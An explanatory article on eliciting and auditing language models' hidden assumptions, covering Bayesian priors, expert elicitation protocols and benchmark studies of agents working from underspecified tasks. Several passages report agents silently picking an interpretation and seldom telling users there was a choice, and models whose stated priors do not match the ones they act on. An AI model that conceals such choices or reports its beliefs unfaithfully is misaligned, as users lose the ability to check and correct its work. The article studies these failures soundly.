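# Eliciting and Auditing the Hidden Assumptions an AI Model Brings to a New Task

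## What a model assumes before it sees any evidence

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to do jobs such as planning a trip, comparing suppliers, or writing software. No description of a job is complete, so the model's answer also depends on values for the details left out. A hidden assumption is one of these values that the answer doesn't mention. Statisticians have long used *elicitation*, a structured procedure for turning a human expert's knowledge into a probability distribution, and researchers have begun to adapt it to reveal the assumptions of language models.

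The assumptions can be ordinary. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. In one example, a traveller without a car books a room based on an itinerary that requires a car. Most of the OpenAI GPT and Anthropic Claude models tested stated their assumptions, while Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's models more often left them out.

Some of a model's assumptions used to be true. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested AI agents (models that act through tools such as web search) on questions about people who had died. When asked directly at high reasoning effort, the agents found the death at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all configurations. When the answer depended on the death but the question didn't ask about it, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort, and agents routinely recommended dead people. In 13 of the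 15 configurations, more than three quarters of these failures came from agents that never checked their assumptions, rather than from poor searching. The drop was smaller for people who had left an office, probably because offices change hands often and models are more inclined to check.

Models often don't ask for information they lack. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different needs, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs on information tasks (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Not asking can cause an agent to fail a task. Agents in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information, but 4–24% when researchers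 withheld some of it and left the agents to decide whether to ask.

Models often guess unstated requirements correctly, though. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. But their guesses change between versions. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text unprompted. Across model updates, drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for omitted requirements as for stated ones. A developer who doesn't know that a model is making an assumption has no reason to test whether the next version still makes it.

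On long jobs, even a careful reader may miss a model's hidden assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using teams of AI agents to verify an operating system kernel. The researchers found it infeasible to review everything the agents implicitly assumed, and one bad assumption could stall a proof for no visible reason. Their crude remedy was to have the agent write down the state of the project, then start a new agent from that document.

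### Bayes' rule and ten parts

An assumption can be a matter of degree. Suppose a manufacturer asks a model what share of a new supplier's parts are defective. The part is a "velter ring", a component invented for this example. The model cannot have read the answer, so it must rely on what it learned in training about parts and suppliers in general. The unknown share, θ (theta), is a number between 0 and 1.

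The *prior* is a probability distribution over θ before anyone considers the evidence at hand. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence for each value that θ might have: two defects in ten parts are quite likely if θ is 0.2 and very unlikely if θ is 0.001. The *posterior* is the distribution over θ once the evidence counts. Bayes' rule connects them. For each value of θ, multiply the prior by the likelihood, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence, so that the results add up to one:

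p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

For a share, the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). If an inspector pulls n parts at random and finds k defective, the likelihood is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a+k and b+n−k. Its mean is

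(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In this formula, a acts as the number of defective parts seen earlier and b as the number of sound ones, so the prior counts as much as a+b observed parts. The formula is also a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share k/n, with weight (a+b)/(a+b+n) on the prior mean.

Now give three models the same parts, and let each follow Bayes' rule exactly from its own prior. The figures are posterior means.

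| Model and prior | No parts seen | 10 parts, 2 defective | 100 parts, 20 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 10% | 17.5% |
| B: Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 25% | 20.6% |
| C: Beta(10, 190) | 5% | 5.7% | 10% |

After ten parts, B's estimate is two and a half times A's, even though both models' arithmetic is correct. A manufacturer who drops any supplier with an estimate above 15% would keep this one using A's estimate and drop it using B's. After a hundred parts, the gap shrinks to about three percentage points. Hidden priors therefore matter most on new tasks, where there is little data to outweigh them.

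Model C shows why a best guess does not fully describe a prior. Before any inspection, A and C both give a best guess of 5%, but C's prior carries the weight of 200 parts and A's only 20, so inspection results barely move C's estimate. The two priors differ in spread, which is usually described by quantiles. A *quantile* is the value below which the unknown lies with a given probability; the median is the 50% quantile. A *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown with a given probability, according to whoever states it. A's 95% credible interval runs from about 0.1% to 17.6%, and C's from about 2.4% to 8.4%. Elicitation protocols therefore collect several quantiles, not just a best guess.

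Models can produce priors in this form on request. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model told that nothing was known about a coin returned Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely. When told that someone was "quite confident" the coin was fair, the model returned Beta(5, 5). That prior carries only as much weight as ten flips, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 21% to 79% heads, which is wider than most people who are quite confident that a coin is fair would accept.

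When the inspector's results go into the prompt, the model adapts to them without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. This is called *in-context learning*. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses lifespans to explain why one might describe it in Bayesian terms. A model estimating a man's lifespan from his present age may use only the description it is given, or it may also use background knowledge of how long men usually live. That background knowledge can be written as a prior.

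Theory gives a reason to expect a model to bring prior assumptions to a new task. If training tasks are drawn from some distribution, the best possible predictor for that training behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is that distribution. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model learns this prediction rule once, in training, and reuses it. It does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicitly stored prior. The user also can't choose the prior, and *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the lack of knowledge and control of it as a major obstacle.

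Real models vary in whether they update as the rule requires. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) showed several models the results of ten coin flips and asked each to predict the number of heads in a hundred more. GPT-4o-mini predicted the same share of heads as in the ten flips, as if a+b were zero, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same period, did not.

### Stated, in use, planted and true

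It is easy to run together four different things here.

If someone asks a model for its prior on the defect rate of velter rings and it replies Beta(1, 19), that is its *stated prior*. Its *prior in use* is the prior that best accounts for its predictions and decisions, whatever it reports. Suppose the same model then sees two defects in ten parts and estimates a defect rate of 25%. Beta(1, 19) would have given 10%, so the model is not using its stated prior. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 4) both give 25%, and a single estimate can't determine both of the prior's parameters. A second sample, judged without the first, can help distinguish them. If it has no defects in ten parts, Beta(1, 1) gives an estimate of 8.3% and Beta(2, 4) gives 12.5%.

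A model's prior is easiest to see when the evidence is uninformative. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A random string is equally likely under all 26 shifts, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. Each model favoured some shifts over others, in its own pattern. Google's Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability around a single shift, perhaps because the textbook Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

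Cheng and colleagues describe the distribution they recover as a summary of the model's behaviour, not an object stored in the model. How accurate that summary can be depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers of highly capable models well and those of weaker models much less well. An incoherent model may not be using anything that deserves to be called a prior.

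A *planted prior* is one that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Most models don't have one. It is useful because researchers know the right answer, provided the training worked. The last of the four is the truth about the world, here the supplier's actual share of defective rings.

Comparing the model's stated prior with its prior in use tests *faithfulness*, or whether the model's report matches its decisions. Comparing the stated prior with the world tests the report's accuracy. Comparing the prior in use with the world shows whether the decisions rest on a sound assumption, which is probably what the manufacturer cares about most. Planting a prior tests whether the elicitation method can recover it.

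A model's stated prior can be accurate, faithful, both or neither. Suppose the true share is 4%. A model that states a prior centred on 5% but acts on one centred on 50% gives an accurate but unfaithful report. If it states 50% and acts on 50%, its report is faithful but badly wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and point out that further training may itself lead a model to verbalize distorted probabilities. A model with an inaccurate prior needs better information, whereas nobody should rely on an unfaithful report in the first place.

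There is already some reason to doubt that models report on themselves well. Song and colleagues asked 14 models to pick their own typical working habits from a list, and the choice matched what the model most often did on 50.9% of the traits, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) is closer to the present case because it deals with probabilities. It compared the priors that models stated for a statistical problem with the priors implied by the same models' in-context predictions, and found the implied ones less informative.

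A single comparison is weak evidence of whether a prior is accurate, because the prior is a distribution and the truth about one supplier is a single number. Under Beta(1, 19), there is a chance of between 4% and 5% that the share exceeds 15%. A supplier at 16% would be surprising but would not refute the prior, since only a run of questions with known answers can do that.

### From human experts to models

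The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If so, one can ask the person for it. *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2024) traces systematic work on eliciting priors back to the 1960s, and engineers soon needed expert judgement. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. His 1975 study combined the failure probabilities of many components and relied heavily on expert judgement where data were missing.

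Later studies showed how much the procedure matters. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a nuclear safety project whose first elicitation relied mainly on in-house experts and the project's own staff, and was strongly criticised by peer reviewers. The team started again with outside experts, trained them in probability judgement, helped them break hard questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and documented the results. The second elicitation produced about 1,000 distributions from about 40 people and was much better received. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, such problems arise because simply asking experts for a number does not yield an accurate probability. They may not be used to expressing doubt that way, and their habits of reasoning introduce biases.

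A model is much easier to question at length than a person. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three subject areas, for a total of 24,000 answers per model. Each question can also be asked in a separate context, a fresh conversation with no trace of the earlier ones. When people state a probability, doing so can influence the decision they make next. Yamin and colleagues avoid this with models by asking for the belief in one context and the decision in another.

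Asking a model the same question repeatedly adds little evidence, however, because the answers largely share the same errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models for priors on regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature affects an outcome. Errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, across paraphrases of the question and even between models from Anthropic and Google. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than taking one.

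Zou and Liu also found that when they hid the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same standard default prior on every attempt. Someone who asks about velter rings without describing the part or the supplier may get a similar stock answer, and could easily mistake it for one specific to velter rings.

Another problem is whether a model reports its probabilities honestly. Psychologists and economists often pay people by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which respondents expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. This works because it is safe to assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues argue that nobody can safely assume a comparable preference in a model, and that a credible incentive is hard to create in a simulation. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a scoring rule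 into the prompt, but no money changes hands. It also compares the reported probabilities with what the models' repeated decisions implied, a check that does not depend on the model having preferences.

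## Deciding which assumptions to ask about

A manufacturer who suspects that a model "assumes the wrong things" about a supplier needs to turn that suspicion into a question with a checkable answer before eliciting the model's assumptions. One such question is "Of the next 1,000 velter rings this supplier delivers, how many will fail inspection?" It specifies a quantity and a set of parts, and someone will eventually know the answer. "Is this supplier reliable?" is too vague, because two people could read the same delivery records and disagree.

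### Parameters and observable quantities

One can ask about a parameter, a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes directly, such as the defect rate θ, or about something observable, such as the number of defective rings in a box. The difference is small for θ, because a defect rate is the share of defective rings in a very long run. The difference is much larger for a regression coefficient. Few engineers could say how the log-odds of a defect change with each degree of furnace temperature, but many could guess how many rings would be defective at each of two temperatures.

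Mikkola and colleagues report some agreement among statisticians that experts should be asked only about observables, although some experts, such as economists, are used to thinking in parameters. A language model has presumably read more econometrics than any economist and will readily supply a coefficient, but it is still better to ask it about observables because people can check its answers. For example, anyone can check an answer about a box of rings by opening the box.

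The drawback is that an observable combines uncertainty about θ with random variation in the sample. For example, two of the priors from the earlier table, Beta(1, 19) and Beta(10, 190), have the same mean of 5% but very different weights. The chance that a box of ten contains no defective ring is 66% under Beta(1, 19) and 61% under Beta(10, 190), so a question about boxes of ten would hardly distinguish them. For a box of 100, the chances are 16% and 1.6%, so a question about the larger box distinguishes them much better.

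An older method for Beta priors, which Mikkola and colleagues describe, uses an imaginary sample instead. The questioner asks the model for the expected defect rate, then asks what it would be after an inspection of ten rings found two defective. If the model answers 5% and then 10%, solving a/(a+b) = 0.05 and (a+2)/(a+b+10) = 0.10 gives Beta(1, 19). This calculation assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule. If the model had answered 5% and then 20%, the equations would give a+b = 0, which is not a valid prior.

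### From answers back to a prior

With several unknowns, the algebra soon becomes unmanageable. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a free Python package that replaces it with simulation. For the velter rings, the procedure would go like this:

1. Choose a statistical model and a family of priors, here a random count of defects in a box of 100 and a Beta(a, b) prior on the defect rate.
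2. Collect answers about the observable, such as the quartiles (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) of the number of defects in a box.
3. Pick starting values for a and b. Draw many defect rates from that prior, simulate a box for each, and compute the quartiles of the simulated boxes.
4. Measure the mismatch between the simulated quartiles and the stated ones.
5. Adjust a and b to shrink the mismatch, and repeat the simulation until it stops shrinking.
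6. Start again from other values and see whether the search ends in the same place.

The mismatch is a weighted sum over all the answers:

L(λ) = Σ w_m × D_m(t_m(λ), t̂_m)

Here λ stands for the numbers that define the prior (a and b), t̂_m is the m-th stated answer, t_m(λ) is its simulated counterpart, D_m measures the distance between them, and w_m sets how much that answer counts.

In Bockting and Bürkner's example, an expert gives quartiles for an outcome in each of three groups (0.64, 1.22 and 1.89 for the first) and for the share of variation that group membership explains. The package uses these twelve numbers to find seven that define the priors. Five runs all reproduced the expert's answers and mostly produced the same seven values. Bockting and Bürkner then dropped the assumption that the priors had standard shapes and let a neural network learn the shapes. The runs still matched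 the expert's answers, but the spread of the priors varied considerably between runs.

So a perfect match doesn't prove that the search has found the expert's prior, because several priors can fit the same answers. Bockting and Bürkner recommend showing the expert these candidate priors. If some look implausible, there were too few questions. The most useful question to add is one for which the remaining candidates imply different answers.

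### Size, structure and purpose

Most elicitation methods deal with size, meaning how large or how likely something is, as in "How many of 1,000 rings will fail inspection?" A model can get size right and still be wrong about other things.

An assumption about structure concerns which inputs matter, whether their effects are additive, or whether cases are independent. A suitable question is: "One ring in a box is defective. What is the chance that another ring from the same box is defective, and what is the chance for a ring from a different box?" If the two answers are equal, the model treats the box as irrelevant. If the first is much higher, it expects defects to come in batches, as they would when a worn tool spoils a whole run. In that case, two defects among ten rings from one box would be weak evidence about the supplier's other boxes. None of the Beta calculations so far account for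 this possibility.

Models have their own structural preferences. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, favoured relationships where one quantity rises steadily with another, though examples in the prompt could shift this preference.

An assumption about purpose concerns what the user wants in cases the instructions don't cover, such as whether a ring that works but has a scratch should count as defective. Only the manufacturer can decide this, because the answer isn't in any inspection record. It is best to ask early, since counting scratches might double the defect rate and make every answer about size obsolete.

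### How models fill the gaps

Researchers have studied gaps in instructions closely, since it is easy to delete part of a request and see what happens. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 pairs of first and final questions from three junior researchers, who reworded each question until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of the pairs, the final question contained information missing from the first. Among those 176 first questions, 45% left out the scope, such as the period or population, 37% left out a precise technical term, and 33% left out a preference about the answer.

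Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Removing all of the details lowered scores against the original question by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. When a question about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood.

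The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, but in no more than 18% of runs on any benchmark. Stating an assumption helps a reader find the problem but doesn't repair the answer. When agents stated one and carried on, their answers generally lost more quality than when they noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly notice the more serious gaps.

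The missing details in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* could have been almost anything, but *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) limited the choice to two columns. Stoisser and colleagues took 51 prediction tasks from data-science competitions, gave the column to be predicted a meaningless name, and added a decoy column with the same spread of values. Five agents built their solution around the decoy in 39–63% of tasks, which is unsurprising because random guessing would have done about as well. The more important result is that at most 4% of final answers told the user there had been a choice. When the agents could ask one question first, they chose the decoy in only 2–24% of tasks.

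An agent can guess wrong and still complete the task, leaving a user who sees only the finished work with no reason to suspect a problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, removing the goal, context or constraints or making them vague. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and got no reply. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. The agents were not being disobedient, since nobody had told them about some of the rules.

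### Examples that fit two rules

Gaps also arise when people show a model examples instead of describing the task. If two rules explain the examples equally well, the model's choice between them shows which rule it already favoured, much as the random strings did in the cipher test.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used this to study GPT-3. In one test, the prompt contained 16 reviews. Positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could depend on either the sentiment or the subject. The researchers then tested GPT-3 on 1,200 reviews for which the two rules gave different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

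Such preferences were hard to override. Across all the tasks, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions used the less conventional rule 30.5% of the time. Explicitly telling it to use that rule raised the figure by only 24 percentage points. Newer models follow instructions far better, but the user still has to know that an instruction is needed.

In a later experiment, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) used examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "choose the first number" and "choose the even number". Given these examples, the model never chose the even number on new lists, but it did so 94% of the time when the examples ruled out the first-number rule.

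More examples with the same ambiguity don't help much. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), models did better with examples that fit only one rule than with ambiguous ones, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight. A model's preference also may not carry over between formats. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that models' preferences for categorising by shape or by colour differed between pictures and text. A manufacturer who tests a model on written inspection notes should therefore repeat the test before giving it photographs.

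*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) acknowledges that such experiments offer only two candidate rules, an important limit because a real task may have any number.

### Assumptions nobody thought of

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had left out, but an ordinary user doesn't, and a questionnaire can reveal only the assumptions its author thought of. If the manufacturer never considers that the rings might come from two factories, he won't ask about factories, and even a carefully elicited defect rate won't reveal the problem.

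Developers' instincts are a poor guide to what needs asking. Yang and colleagues found that models already met 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told. The models met only 23% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Writing down every requirement can reduce accuracy, which fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. To find candidate requirements, Yang and colleagues collected existing prompts, had a model brainstorm possible failures, and had it look for mistakes in actual outputs. The last method can turn up problems that nobody predicted.

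Asking the model to list its own assumptions takes little effort and is worth doing, but the list will probably be incomplete. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) showed models five solved picture puzzles and asked for the rule behind the answers. The models gave generic rules, such as picking the most prominent object, even though they had been told that a rule existed.

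The assumptions that models miss seem to vary by field. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), coding agents were best at clarifying the intent and scope of a job, but OpenAI's Codex covered only 42% of the expected points about how the code was organised and what the data meant. On general-knowledge questions, models were weak on scope. When Su and Cardie asked older models to explain why a question was ambiguous in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the models cited missing scope much less often than people did. Yet scope is what Wen and colleagues' researchers most often forgot to state.

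Another approach, which doesn't rely on the model to describe its own assumptions, is to vary the instructions one detail at a time and compare the outputs. If adding "count scratched rings as defective" changes nothing, the model was probably counting them already. Each version needs several runs, because outputs also vary by chance. But this method can only reveal assumptions that someone thinks to test. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) proposes that chat interfaces show several interpretations side by side by default. Users would then have fewer alternatives to think of themselves, but they would still see only the interpretations the model came up with.

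One can also ask the model explicitly when it would want clarification, which is better than waiting for it to ask questions. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested recognised ambiguous questions fairly well when asked to judge them, often 60–80% of the time, but when simply answering they asked a clarifying question at most about 5% of the time. They also judged many clear questions to be ambiguous.

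Newer models ask more questions, but unevenly. Under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of Stoisser and colleagues' ambiguous columns and never asked when the column was clear. Under the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked how its work would be scored when that information was missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most constraint violations. This makes sense, since a missing prohibition doesn't stop the work the way a missing goal does.

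Given these weaknesses, it seems sensible to use the model's list to find further questions, test the important assumptions by varying the instructions, and have someone who knows the trade look for what is still missing.

### Making sure the task is new

If a model saw the answer in training, asking for its prior will only retrieve a memory. A simple memorisation test is to show the model the opening rows of a dataset and ask for the next ones. If it reproduces them exactly, it has almost certainly seen the data. Failing the test is weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the answer, because it may have seen an article that reported the average but none of the rows.

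Private data are safer. *AutoElicit*, for example, included a private medical dataset, and a manufacturer can use its own inspection logs. But outsiders can't repeat a test that uses private data.

Invented entities, such as the velter ring, avoid that problem. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) made up words such as "structalade", from "structure" and "marmelade", and confirmed that none appeared in their small models' training text. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so the nearest substitute is a web search for the invented name.

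Regneri and colleagues avoided random strings such as "wd134x" because these resemble no natural word and might have confused the results. But a name made of familiar pieces has associations. "Velter" is new, but a model will probably associate "ring" with the piston rings and seals described in its training data. Revealing such associations is part of the purpose of the elicitation, but it is worth trying several names to see how much the answer depends on the word. An invented part also has no true defect rate, so it can show what a model assumes but not whether the assumption is accurate.

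The questioner can calculate an unpublished statistic from raw data, such as the share of rings from a factory's oldest machine that failed inspection on Mondays. The questioner then knows the right answer, but the model is unlikely to have seen it, even if its training data included the raw log. The model must not have access to the log or to a search tool during the test. The statistic should also differ clearly from any published one, or a model could get it nearly right by repeating the factory's overall defect rate.

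## Asking for quantiles and fitting a distribution

Once the manufacturer has a question with a checkable answer, he can ask for a distribution. The usual approach with a human expert is to ask for a few quantiles and fit a curve to them. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) explains how this works in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a protocol he helped to develop. Each expert first answers alone, and the process ends with a group discussion.

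### Limits, median, quartiles, curve

Suppose the expert is an engineer who knows similar suppliers, and the unknown is the share of this supplier's velter rings that are defective. The interview has five steps:

1. The engineer gives plausible limits, a low and a high value that she would be very surprised to see the truth fall outside. She says 1% and 30%. The questioner asks her to imagine a report that the share is 31%. Unless she would suspect a mistake in the report, she should raise her upper limit.
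2. She gives her median, the value that the share is equally likely to be above or below. She says 9%.
3. She gives her quartiles by splitting each half into two equally likely parts. She says 5% and 13.5%. The truth should now be equally likely to fall in any of the four ranges, and the questioner asks whether she really believes that.
4. Software finds the curve that best matches the median and quartiles.
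5. The questioner shows her the curve and what it implies, and she revises her answers if it doesn't reflect her views.

A Beta distribution is the natural curve for a share. Beta(2, 18) comes closest to the engineer's answers among those with whole-number parameters. It puts 24.5% of the probability below 5%, 52.0% below 9% and 74.8% below 13.5%, where she said 25%, 50% and 75%. The match isn't exact because she gave three numbers and the curve has only two parameters. The prior has a mean of 10% and counts as much as 2 + 18 = 20 observed parts. If an inspector then finds two defects in ten parts, the estimate rises to (2 + 2)/(20 + 10), or 13.3%.

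The curve also implies probabilities that the engineer never stated, such as an 8% chance that more than a fifth of the rings are defective and a 42% chance that a box of ten contains no defective ring. If either figure seems wrong to her, she can change her quartiles or try another family of curves. In 2014, O'Hagan ran a workshop on how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The experts rejected the first curve because it was not lopsided enough. They accepted a second one even though it assigned zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, because they thought such a fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

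### Why the limits come first

O'Hagan illustrates the reasons for this order with experiments on people who attended his courses. In one, he told them that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the 2011 census question on religion. He then asked for the probability that more than 8 million of these people were Muslims, and the probability that more than 2 million were. The order of the questions was random, and nobody saw the second before answering the first. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. The same thing happened in each of the ten courses, with one exception.

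This effect is called *anchoring*. People start from whatever number is in front of them and don't move far enough from it. The SHELF questioner therefore doesn't suggest any numbers, but the engineer's own numbers can still anchor her. If she gave her best guess first, she would probably set her limits too close to it. Starting with the limits makes her think about extreme cases before she settles on a favourite value. When she reaches the median, she has an anchor on each side, and their effects should roughly cancel out.

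A 95% interval is hard to elicit because people seem to hear both "95% confident" and "almost sure" as "very likely", and give much the same number for each. O'Hagan asked another class to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow Airport, a journey that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed. Others first gave a "plausible" bound, a time they were almost sure it would not exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. SHELF therefore uses the plausible limits only to get the expert thinking, and normally leaves them out of the fit. Quartiles are easier because the expert only has to judge whether two ranges are equally likely. Cooke's protocol, another leading one, typically asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which O'Hagan considers unwise.

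The taxi experiment used one small class, and O'Hagan presents it as an illustration rather than proof. No one knows which full protocol is most accurate, because a fair test would require randomly assigning many real experts to protocols and asking them questions whose answers later became known.

### Chips in bins, or a mean and a standard deviation

In the *roulette method*, the questioner divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert places chips in the bins to show how likely each bin is. With 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 5%, and the placed chips form a rough histogram. If the bins are three percentage points wide, starting at zero, an engineer with the beliefs above might place 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 chips.

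Experts find it simple to place chips in bins, but the choice of bins affects the answer. O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. One version had a single bottom category, "less than 60", which received an average probability of 0.077. The other split it into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50", which together received 0.104, about a third more. The sample was small, but the result fits an older finding that people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. Experts may also arrange their chips to make a pleasing shape. For these reasons, SHELF's guidance is to prefer quartiles, or *tertiles*, which split the range into three equally likely parts.

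Some evidence favours drawing the whole distribution. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which crowdworkers built a distribution in a graphical interface. Statistics calculated from those distributions were more accurate than the same statistics requested directly. The experiment compared drawing with direct requests, not with a SHELF interview, where judgements are challenged and revised, so it doesn't show which method is better for experts.

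One can also ask for a mean m and a standard deviation s, a measure of how far the truth is likely to be from the mean. For a Beta distribution, these determine the weight of the prior:

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

Then a is m times this total, and b is the rest. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for eliciting priors, turns a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 into Beta(7.6, 14.1) this way. It can also fit a distribution to quantiles, which helps with lopsided beliefs that a mean and standard deviation can't capture.

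The formula is very sensitive to the standard deviation, s. With a mean of 10%, a standard deviation of 5 points gives a weight of 35 parts, 6.5 points gives about 20, and 10 points gives only 8. Few people have a feel for these differences. Two answers determine two parameters exactly, so the questioner never sees a mismatch that might reveal that the curve has the wrong shape.

### Asking a model for numbers

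A model can answer in any of these formats in a single message. *OPENESTIMATE*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, is the largest direct comparison of formats covered here. They asked models to estimate 178 statistics from three datasets: job listings from Glassdoor, company finances from Pitchbook and health records from NHANES, a US national survey. Most questions included up to three randomly chosen conditions, as in the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. These statistics have definite values but are unlikely to appear in any published text.

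Renda and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Meta's Llama, three OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3. For each statistic, each model gave a type of distribution and its parameters. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, misread units so badly that the researchers left it out of much of the analysis.

To measure what a prior was worth, Renda and colleagues compared it with a small random sample. For example, they drew five patients from the relevant group and estimated the statistic from those five and a nearly flat prior. On average, most models' errors were at least as large as those of the estimates from five records, and some were much larger. In this sense, the priors were worth about five samples. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the better models.

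| Dataset | Prior beats 5 records | Prior beats 30 records | Prior plus 5 records beats flat prior plus 5 | Prior plus 30 records beats flat prior plus 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Pitchbook | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| NHANES | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

The last two columns are more encouraging, because even a poor prior usually improved the estimate when combined with data. In the company data, 30 records did no better against the prior than 5 did, probably because a few enormous companies dominate the averages and a small sample usually misses them.

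"Five samples" may provide very little information, depending on the quantity being estimated. If 5% of velter rings are defective, five random rings will all be sound 77% of the time, and a flat Beta(1, 1) prior then gives an estimate of 1/7, or 14%. The engineer's 10% would be much closer. The manufacturer could also get a closer estimate by inspecting a few dozen rings.

In the health data, models tended to be more accurate when their priors were narrower, but this did not reliably hold for jobs or company finances. The best models were overconfident about companies and health and underconfident about jobs, so a user can't apply the same correction to every subject.

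Renda and colleagues also tried three answer formats on o4-mini and GPT-4o: naming a distribution and its parameters, giving five quantiles, and giving a mean and a standard deviation. The format made no important difference to accuracy or calibration, and neither did the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), the randomness setting or the amount of reasoning.

The quantile prompt didn't follow the SHELF sequence, so this result doesn't show that the sequence is useless for models. The prompt requested the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles in one reply, from lowest to highest, without any challenge. It also contained worked examples full of numbers, which a SHELF questioner would avoid. The result does suggest that changing the form of the answer doesn't by itself improve what the model knows. Both models are also well behind current ones.

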